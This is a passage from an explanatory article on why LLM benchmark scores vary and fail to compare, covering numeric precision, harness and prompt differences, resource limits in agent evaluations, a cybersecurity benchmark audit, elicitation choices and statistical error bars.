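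With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, so each one counts for more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. This reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so near-ties can occur at many points in its output. Two non-reasoning models varied by less than two points on AIME'24.

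Yuan and colleagues then repeated the tests in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant decimal digits, compared with two or three for BF16. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared, and the largest standard deviation they report on MATH500 or the easy programming problems was 0.37 points. FP32 needs more memory, so they also built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. They recommend FP32 for a single run with greedy decoding. When more compute is available, they prefer several runs at a temperature above zero, reported with an average and error bars.

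Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how the GPU schedules parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and rejects. The measurements are compatible with the lab's account, because the 12 settings differed in batch size or hardware, and either can change the order without any randomness in scheduling. Of the two remedies, batch-invariant software makes repeated runs match on one machine, but its results may still change with a different GPU or software version. Higher precision reduces differences between machines but does not guarantee identical outputs.

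At temperatures above zero, the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Evaluators can fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this sampling and not the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had almost no effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect was similar in size across models, so rounding is unlikely to favour one model's score over another's.

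### An attempt to reproduce HELM's records

Rounding is only one reason a rerun can fail to match a published result. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found several others in *Every Eval Ever* when they reran part of HELM, the Stanford evaluation framework. They tested three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks, converted their results and HELM's official records to a shared format, and compared the two item by item.

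To make sure that the official and new scores they compared belonged to the same item, they gave each item a hash, a short code computed from its full prompt and first correct answer. If even one character differs, the hashes differ. They then counted how often an item's two scores were the same. They could compare 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs this way.

The other three were the three models' results on Entity-Matching, a benchmark in which a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official and new runs used the same 1,000 item IDs, but no item had the same text in both. HELM uses a fixed random seed to choose items from a table of candidate pairs. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling tables, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed chose different pairs. Batzner and colleagues recovered the official items by going back to the older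 versions of pandas and a related library. Anyone who had matched the records by ID would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

The largest disagreement among the other 39 pairs came from Pythia-6.9B on a test of logical reasoning. In the official records, its replies were empty and scored zero, while in the new run they contained text and had low scores above zero. More detailed HELM files showed that the model had produced text in the official run too, but each reply began with a line break. HELM was set to cut off replies at the first line break, which left nothing to grade. The official run used a hosting company, Together.ai, while the new one used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. The shared records included the empty replies but not the company that had served the model, which Batzner and colleagues had to work out from HELM's own files.

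On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, official and new scores agreed on about 92% of comparisons for each model. This could look like a failure to reproduce 8% of the results, but WikiFact runs at temperature 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting an item right on any run, two independent runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

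p² + (1 − p)².

Expected agreement is 50% for p = 0.5 and about 92% for p = 0.04. When p differs between items, average agreement is higher than the formula gives for the average p, because models nearly always get the easiest items right and the hardest ones wrong. The formula also assumes that both runs follow the same procedure, but the official records held one reply per item and the new ones held five. Batzner and colleagues conclude that the agreement is consistent with random sampling, though a change in the serving software may explain some of the difference. A 92% agreement rate also does not show whether the average score changed, because items that went from wrong to right may have cancelled out those that went the other way.

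Smaller disagreements remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia-6.9B. The items matched and the replies were not empty, but some answers had changed. The records could not show whether the cause was the copy of the model, its numerical precision or the software that ran it.

### When the computer is part of the test

In a question-answering test, the computer that runs the pipeline can affect a score through rounding or failed requests. An agent also uses a computer to do the task. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands, an agent may install software, write a program and run tests on it. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a limited share of the machine's memory and processing power. If the container runs out of memory, the system may shut it down, causing the agent to fail the task.

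In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much these limits matter. Anthropic had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The service behind the leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

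Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at 1x. A difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if resources had no effect.

Raising the resource limits from 1x to 3x cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was small enough to be noise. Most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution, so avoiding the crash did not help them. Going from 3x to no limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had turned into a success, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The extra resources also helped agents solve problems, for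 example by letting them install large packages or run memory-intensive tests.

| Change in limits | Fall in infrastructure errors | Rise in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 3.7 points | Within noise |
| 3x to no limit | 1.6 points | Almost 4 points |

A memory limit can favour some agents over others. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing several large data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task rewards economical use of memory or good use of large tools. Anthropic considers both legitimate to test, as long as the evaluator reports the limits.

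The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark that needs fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly and agents have time limits.

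Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state two numbers for each resource, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system shuts the container down. The two numbers should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Until evaluators standardise and publish such settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points.

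Terminal-Bench adopted this method in version 4.0, released in August 2026. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration experiments. Tasks first ran with far more resources than they were likely to need. The developers then chose settings low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5, however, sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but the developers also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19, so the calibration may not explain all of the improvement. Generous limits also mean that agents gain little on the benchmark by using less time or fewer resources.

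Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers what to do with old results. If the first number changes, agents have to redo the tasks because their environment or the set of tasks has changed. If the second changes, evaluators can keep the agents' work but have to grade it again. If only the third changes, old results remain valid. The new limits changed the agents' environment, which is one reason the version after 3.0 was 4.0 and not 3.1.

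### What to pin and what to store

Rerunning an evaluation requires knowing its original settings, which published descriptions often leave out. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. Descriptions can also be wrong. The paper on CyberMetric, one of the eight, specifies a temperature of 1, but its released script in effect uses greedy decoding. For one model, Primus-Merged, the two versions gave scores 40 points apart and different grades on 274 of 500 questions. It is therefore safer to pin settings (fix them at exact values) in the code that runs the test. A record that allows a rerun needs at least the following.

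- The model's exact version. For a hosted model this is the full identifier, often with a date, and for an open model it is the revision or hash of the downloaded files.
- The provider that served the model and the time of the run. Two companies can serve the same open model with different software and settings.
- The inference engine and its version, with the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch settings where the evaluator knows them.
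- The code commit, which identifies one exact state of the evaluation code. If an LLM judge did the grading, the record also needs the judge's version, prompt and temperature.
- A hash of the dataset. It should cover the final prompts and reference answers, because the source files for Entity-Matching were the same in both runs.
- The container image, which preserves the versions of all the libraries. For agents, the evaluator should add the guaranteed resources, the hard limits and the time limit.
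- The logs, including error messages and each reply as it was before the software trimmed it.

Even a complete record does not guarantee that a result can be reproduced if the model runs on someone else's servers. The provider may change its hardware, its batching or the model itself without telling users, and a later reader can only guess from a timestamp which version was running. The provider may also withdraw the model, after which evaluators can only re-score stored replies. If the scorer was a hosted LLM judge that has also been withdrawn, they cannot repeat the original grading either. An open model remains available as long as someone keeps a copy, which is a good reason to use one as the judge for a benchmark meant to last.

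## When two scores can be compared

A complete record lets someone reproduce a score, but it does not make that score comparable with another. LLaMA 65B, a language model Meta released in 2023, got 63.7% on MMLU in one harness and 48.8% in another. Both scores are reproducible, but a reader who saw them in separate tables could easily think they came from two models, one much weaker than the other.

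Two scores are comparable, for a given purpose, if the gap between them comes from what the reader wants to compare and not from a difference between the pipelines. Suppose pipeline P tests model a and pipeline Q tests model b. The gap between their scores is

S_P(a) − S_Q(b) = [S_P(a) − S_Q(a)] + [S_Q(a) − S_Q(b)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of changing the pipeline on model a's score. The right-hand bracket is the gap between the two models' scores under pipeline Q. Readers usually want the right-hand bracket, but two published scores give only the sum of the two.

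### Three ways to run MMLU

The LLaMA discrepancy appeared on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The leaderboard used lm-eval, and its MMLU scores for LLaMA were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's investigation, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, compared three implementations on the same eight models: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, HELM's version, and lm-eval's version as of January 2023. All three put five worked examples before each question.

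The prompts were nearly the same. The original code and HELM began the prompt with a line naming the subject, which lm-eval left out. HELM and lm-eval put "Question:" before the question, and only lm-eval put "Choices:" before the options.

The scoring differed more. The original code compares the likelihoods the model assigns to the four letters A to D. HELM has the model write its answer and checks that it is the correct letter. If the likeliest next token is some other word, such as "Zygote", HELM marks the answer wrong, while the original code ignores that word and may still mark the answer correct. lm-eval also compared likelihoods, but of the full options, letter and text together.

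| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

HELM and the original code agree to within 2.4 points on all eight models, so the scoring of full options probably explains most of lm-eval's difference. However, Hugging Face did not test the prompt and the scoring separately. A reader cannot correct for the difference by adding a constant, because it varies by model. Compared with HELM, lm-eval's scores were 14.9 points lower for LLaMA 65B, 4.4 lower for Falcon 40B and 7.7 higher for GPT-NeoX-20B.

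When LLaMA 65B's lm-eval score is compared with Falcon 40B's HELM score, LLaMA appears to be 8.3 points behind. In the formula, that is −14.9 for the change of pipeline plus 6.6 for LLaMA's lead under HELM. Running both models through one harness removes the −14.9, but the result still depends on which harness is used. LLaMA leads by 6.6 points under HELM and trails by 3.9 under lm-eval.

Contributors to lm-eval later changed its MMLU code to match the original, so lm-eval's own scores from before and after the change are not comparable either. Batzner and colleagues keep both LLaMA scores in their shared repository as valid records, with metadata that shows the discrepancy.

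Such gaps also appear between developers and outside testers. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who got 65.22% on MMLU where Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8%, both with five worked examples. In general, it attributes such discrepancies to developers publishing too little about their prompts for others to recreate them and not using open evaluation frameworks.

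### One loss, two perplexities

Scores can differ even when the prompt, the model and every probability are the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. The total loss L is the log-likelihood of the whole text with its sign reversed, and

perplexity = exp(L / N)

where N is the length of the text. The length can be in tokens, words or bytes. For the model Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues show that the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The two figures imply that the text has about 1.28 tokens per word.

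Unlike the MMLU scores, these can be converted without running anything, because the reader needs only the token and word counts. There are 1.28 tokens per word, and 5.47 to the power 1.28 is about 8.8.

The unit matters most when the models have different tokenizers. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 2,000 on a text of 1,000 words, so they predict it equally well. The text is 1,250 tokens for one model and 1,600 for the other. Their perplexities per word are both 7.39, but per token they are 4.95 and 3.49, which makes the model that cuts text into smaller pieces look better.

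### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Hugging Face investigated because a well-known model had a surprising score. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published a systematic search for such problems. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four open models specialised in cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they reconstructed one pipeline from the documentation and another from the released code, and noted where the two differed.

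They found 15 failure modes, which they define as recurring features of an evaluation that can change a score without any change in the model's ability. They checked every benchmark for every failure mode and found a problem in 34 of the 120 combinations. SecBench had the fewest problems (two) and CTI-Bench had the most (eight).

| Stage | Failure mode | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Questions nearly all test recall, or nearly all test analysis | Over 95% of questions, in 5 benchmarks |
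| Dataset | The answer key is wrong | 238 of 998 suspect questions |
| Prompt | The model misreads a placeholder in the answer format | 90.9 points below other models |
| Prompt | Instruction and question imply different numbers of answers | One-letter replies to 33% of multi-answer questions |
| Prompt | The template does not suit the model | 48 points below other models |
| Inference | A stop sequence cuts off the reply | 85.9 points |
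| Inference | The length limit is too low for the service | 81.1 points |
| Inference | The paper and the code use different sampling | 40 points |
| Extraction | Different rules read different answers in one reply | 79.7 points |
| Extraction | Unreadable replies drop out of the denominator | 99.8 points |
| Extraction | High is good on one task and bad on a similar one | 5 ranks |
| Extraction | The prompting style moves answers to where the rule does not look | 40 points |
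| Aggregation | Likelihood scoring and written answers disagree | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | Tasks give credit by different rules | 70 points |
| Aggregation | Scores with different denominators appear side by side | 90.5 points |

These are worst cases, and several affected only one model. The evidence for them also varies in strength, and the strongest comes from re-scoring stored replies. For example, RedSage-Bench's code computes several scores from the same replies without marking one as official. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Because the replies were identical, the matching rule accounts for the entire 79.7-point difference.

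Regenerating the replies can show that the score changes, but the new replies may also differ for other reasons, and a repair often changes several settings at once. Berriche and colleagues could not isolate the effect of two of the prompt failures, so they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. This is weaker evidence, because a weak model would score below the others even without the failure.

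Correcting the stop sequence required re-generation. RedSage-Bench's script ends a reply at the first line break, which works for a model that starts with its answer. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, with a line break near the start. The script therefore stored an empty reply every time, and Qwen3.6, the only model with this problem, scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, left enough room for the reasoning to finish, and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer, which raised the score to 85.9%.

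The method used to score multiple-choice answers can also reverse a ranking. On RedSage-Bench, with the stop sequence removed, extracting the letter from a written reply gave Qwen3.6 85.9% and Gemma-4 45.7%. Likelihood scoring gave them 59.2% and 86.6%. Written answers do not always favor Qwen3.6, which scored 57.0% with them and 80.0% by likelihood on the security questions in MMLU. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method better in general.

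#### Checking the answer keys

Even when models share a pipeline, a wrong answer key penalises those that answer correctly. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same "wrong" option. GPT-5.4, with access to authoritative security sources, then checked 998 of them.

It judged 238 keys to be wrong, 653 to be right and 91 to be uncertain. In the remaining 16 cases, both the key and the models were wrong. One question asked for the total length of an internet packet with a 32-byte payload and a 20-byte header. The key was 60 bytes, but most models correctly answered 52.

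The 23.8% figure (238 of 998) is the share of wrong keys among questions that already looked suspicious, not among all questions in these benchmarks. The 238 make up about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but the true number of wrong keys may be higher, because the method misses any error that the models share with the key or on which their answers are scattered. The checker can also be wrong. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. Two thirds of the flags were false alarms, so a benchmark maintainer who changed the key whenever most models disagreed with it would introduce more errors than they removed.

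#### Similar tasks, different rankings

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether a model can rate the severity of a software flaw and name the group behind an attack, but their rankings of ten models agree only weakly on each task. Berriche and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.29 means the two severity tasks order 29 of the 45 pairs of models the same way and 16 the opposite way.

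CTI-Bench and AthenaBench score severity and attribution differently. For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average error, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, where higher is better, using a constant (7.7) that appears in its configuration file but not in its paper. For attribution, CTI-Bench has a lenient score that gives credit for related groups, while AthenaBench accepts only the correct group. Berriche and colleagues blame these scoring rules for most of the disagreement. They may be right, but the tasks also use different questions, and the attribution tasks have only 50 and 100 of them, so chance could account for some of it.

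### Rankings under one harness

To see how much the pipelines affected the rankings, Berriche and colleagues built a harness that keeps nine settings the same across benchmarks, as far as each benchmark's purpose allows. They left the questions and answer keys unchanged and ran all ten models again.

CyberMetric scores ranged from 1.0% to 96.8% under the original pipeline and from 85.2% to 96.2% under the new harness, so most of the apparent difference between models came from the pipeline. On CTI-Bench, the average score rose by only 1.3 points.

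Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The tenth, GPT-5.4, never moved by more than one. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. On the security questions in MMLU, all four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places, which would matter to anyone who had chosen a specialised model for its rank. The old and new rankings on that benchmark were negatively correlated, at −0.47. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six.

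To check whether the choice of questions could explain these moves, Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions at random 5,000 times. Every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. They did not repeat the models' runs, so they cannot say how much the rankings would change between runs.

Berriche and colleagues describe their harness as a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator, so the new rankings are not necessarily the true ones. Four of its choices have reasonable alternatives: using an LLM judge to read the answers, counting unreadable replies as wrong, giving no partial credit, and scoring written answers instead of likelihoods. The judge ignores formatting errors, which is appropriate because none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test formatting.

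GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models under test. Berriche and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the stored replies of nine models, including GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gained only 0.22 points from grading itself. The choice of judge seems to matter much less than the other three choices. All these figures come from cybersecurity, and the audit did not test whether other fields have similar problems.

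### One protocol for all, or each model at its best

The obvious remedy is to test every model in exactly the same way. The argument for this has three steps.

1. A gap between two scores combines a difference between the models with any difference between the pipelines.
2. If every model runs under an identical protocol, the pipelines do not differ.
3. The gap therefore reflects the models.

An identical protocol also prevents a developer from picking settings that favor its own model. The score gap does show which model does better under that protocol, but concluding that this model is more capable also requires that the protocol suit all the models about equally well. RedSage-Bench's script failed this condition when it applied the same stop sequence to ten models and erased the answers of one. CyberMetric's prompt ended with the placeholder "ANSWER: X", and six models replaced the X with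 a letter, as intended. Gemma-4 mostly copied the placeholder, and Foundation-Sec returned an empty reply to 490 of 500 questions.

The alternative is elicitation, in which the evaluator adjusts the prompts, tools and settings until each model shows what it can do.

1. The evaluator wants to know what each model is able to do.
2. A model can fail a task under one group of settings and succeed under another.
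3. The settings that suit one model may not suit another.
4. The evaluator should therefore find good settings for each model separately and compare the results.

The audit strongly supports steps 2 and 3. Step 1 depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A bank that will use one fixed prompt cares little about what a model could do with a better one. But for someone testing whether a model could help carry out a cyberattack, missing an ability is a serious mistake, because attackers will look for good settings too.

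Even after step 4, an evaluator can't be sure of having found the best settings, so an elicited score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If one team spends a month on its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the difference in scores may come from the extra time. A large enough scaffold can also do part of the task itself.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the settings are part of what is being tested or part of how it is measured. Someone who buys a model with its provider's tools will see the tools as part of the product, while a researcher comparing the models themselves will want the tools held constant.

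### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a benchmark with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports that the 100% required a "provider adapter". The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so that it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the agent succeeds and how few actions it needs.

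The two setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published for an earlier version of the model, describes both. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

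ARC Prize adopted the second setup after a dispute. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the official test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize answered that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests the technical setup along with the model. They also disagreed about whether the official harness relied on an older type of interface that lacked useful features. If it did, the standardised setup is open to objection even by its own standard of fairness, because a shared interface is neutral only if it serves all the models equally well.

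By September, ARC Prize was publishing both scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. The harness also affected how much scores varied with reasoning effort, which users can set on models like Astra. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while with the Provider Adapter they were between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level.

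GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% shows that the model can solve these games efficiently, so its 70.3% doesn't mean that the remaining 30 points are beyond it. The 70.3% is the score to compare with another model's Standard score, because subtracting that Standard score from 100% would measure the adapter as well as the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison of this mismatched kind, which set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against 7.8%. The matching figure for GPT-6 Astra was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

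A fair comparison of models at their best would need a comparable adapter for each provider. It would also need a harder test, because the current one cannot distinguish between two models that both score about 100%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the Standard score rose by 7.6 points and the adapted score by 0.1.

Some results should not count as the model's best. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, and the model built search programs and maze solvers. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the human testers had no such help. It now reports Standard and Provider Adapter results separately, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how they differ.

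### Constant grading, flexible generation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates generating replies from grading them. Grading should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. How far to standardise the prompts and inference settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The prompt has to stay fixed to show which model works better with it, but a prompt that works badly with a model is a poor test of what that model can do.

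Under this rule, both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The games and scoring were the same and only the generation differed, so each score can be used to answer a different question. The bank described earlier would test every model with the prompt it plans to use, while a cyberattack tester would adapt the prompt to each model.

The rule is sound but leaves two problems. Constant grading can still be unfair if the grader is crude. A scorer that accepts only a bare letter applies the same test to every model but penalizes those that write longer replies, so the evaluator has to check that the grader correctly parses every model's answer style. Likelihood scoring also cannot be divided into generation and grading, because it produces no reply to grade. An evaluator who uses likelihoods for Gemma-4 and written answers for Qwen3.6 has changed both.

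### Tuning on items that do not count

When evaluators are allowed to adapt the prompt, they risk tuning on the same items that produce the reported result. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the benchmark into three sets with no items in common.

- The exploratory set has a handful of items, perhaps two to five. The evaluator reads the model's replies to them and tries things out by hand.
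- The tuning set typically has 70–80% of the items. The evaluator uses it to compare prompts, settings and tools.
- The evaluation set has the remaining 20–30%. The evaluator does not look at it during tuning and runs it only once the protocol is final.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can spare a smaller share for tuning.

Tuning the prompt on the reported items inflates the score even if no prompt is better than any other. Suppose a model would get 70% of an endless supply of similar questions right with any of 20 prompts. On a benchmark of 100 items, the prompts' scores would vary around 70% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the 20 results were independent, the best of them would average about 78%, eight points above what the same prompt would average on fresh items.

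In practice the inflation is usually smaller than this, because the prompts are all tested on the same items and tend to produce correct answers on the same ones. But tuning can also add a bias that isn't due to chance. An evaluator who reads the failures may write instructions that fix only those questions, such as a reminder about a unit that appears in three of them.

A developer that tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's gives its own model more chances to score well by luck. Testing the chosen prompts on separate items removes the advantage from luck, but not the advantage from having found a better prompt. To remove that too, the evaluator has to put similar effort into tuning each model. The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

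Holding back 20–30% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 items for evaluation would give an evaluation set of about 40 to 60 items and roughly double the random error in the score. The score also couldn't be compared directly with published scores on all 198 items, since the held-back items may be easier or harder than the rest. To compare several models, an evaluator therefore has to run all of them on the same held-back items.

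## Variance: how uncertain a score is

Suppose two models answer the same 500 items under the same protocol. Model A gets 400 right (80%) and model B gets 385 (77%). The 3-point gap might be due to chance, though not to a difference between pipelines. B might have scored higher than A on another 500 items of the same kind, or on a second run with the same items.

### Sources of variation

Chance affects a score in at least four ways. The benchmark contains only some of the items that would have served equally well. Sampling makes the model's replies partly random, and even at temperature zero, rounding can change them. The prompt uses one of many possible wordings. Finally, a model still in development comes from a single training run, and another random seed would have produced a slightly different model.

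Which of these sources of variance matter depends on the claim. A bank that will always use one prompt does not need to account for variation in prompt wording. A researcher who claims that a new training recipe produces better models has to account for differences between training runs. A customer choosing between two released models does not, because each exists in only one version.

The evidence on how much scores vary between training runs is mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds and found that the results varied roughly twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test items would explain. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, about the same as repeated evaluations of one model, though three runs give a poor estimate. The variation also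 depends on the benchmark. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared eight seeds of a small model and found that answers varied most on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge. The model gives the wrong options in these tests nearly as much probability as the right ones, so a slight shift can change its choice.

Findings on how much prompt changes affect scores appear to conflict. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four prompt wordings on MMLU questions and got average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between items accounted for about 80%. But in *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute up to half of a model's variance to changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, and report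 that a single such change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

These studies measured different things. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual right-or-wrong answers. A typo that turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right adds to that variance without changing the average. They also ran each prompt only once, so the share they attribute to prompts includes some of the model's randomness. Messing excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran past the length limit, and counting them as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. It is better to repair a prompt that breaks the pipeline than to include its effect in an error bar.

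Adding items does not reduce the error from using a single prompt. Suppose a model's score varies across reasonable prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the choice of 500 items adds an error of 1.8 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error is about 2.1 points. With 50,000 items, it would still be about 1.0 point. To reduce it further, the evaluator has to average over several prompts. The same applies to using a single LLM judge. On a safety benchmark that Messing examined, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 43.8%.

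### Accuracy on these items and on others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential items similar to those. The same average can estimate both, but each estimate needs a different error bar.

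Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the error for the wider population. Let p be the chance that the model gets a given item right on one trial. If the evaluator runs K trials on each of n items, the average score has variance

Var = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / n

Var(p) is large when the model finds some items much harder than others. E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, and reflects how much the model's results vary on the same item. An item the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to this average, and one it gets right half the time adds the most. The square root of the score's variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score, and intervals built this way should contain the true score about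 95% of the time.

With one trial per item, the two parts add up to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, so

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

For model A, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, so its score is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. When items can earn partial credit, the evaluator instead uses the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n.

For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so Var(p) drops out and the variance is E[p(1 − p)]/(nK). For example, if a model has a 0.9 chance of success on half of a benchmark's 100 items and a 0.5 chance on the rest, Var(p) is 0.04 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.17.

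| Trials per item | Standard error for items like these | Standard error for these 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 0 |

More trials can remove all the error for these 100 items, but reducing the error for the wider population below 2.0 points requires more items.

The spread of scores across repeated runs on the same items is weak evidence of how a model would do on new items, but evaluators often use it as if it measured that. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images and video, found standard deviations below 0.5 points across three such runs, and warns that these are no basis for judging whether two models differ. The error bars on Terminal-Bench 2.0's leaderboard also came from repeated trials of the same 89 tasks. Messing shows that those bars separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs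 of models, but that no pair stays separate once the calculation allows for other tasks and other harnesses. The published bars are valid for those 89 tasks with that harness, which is a narrower claim than most leaderboard readers have in mind.

People also make the opposite mistake of using √(a(1 − a)/n) for benchmark accuracy. The formula includes the uncertainty from sampling the items, so the interval is too wide. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer checking whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of regression tests needs the narrower interval, while the bank needs the wider one because its customers will send new emails.

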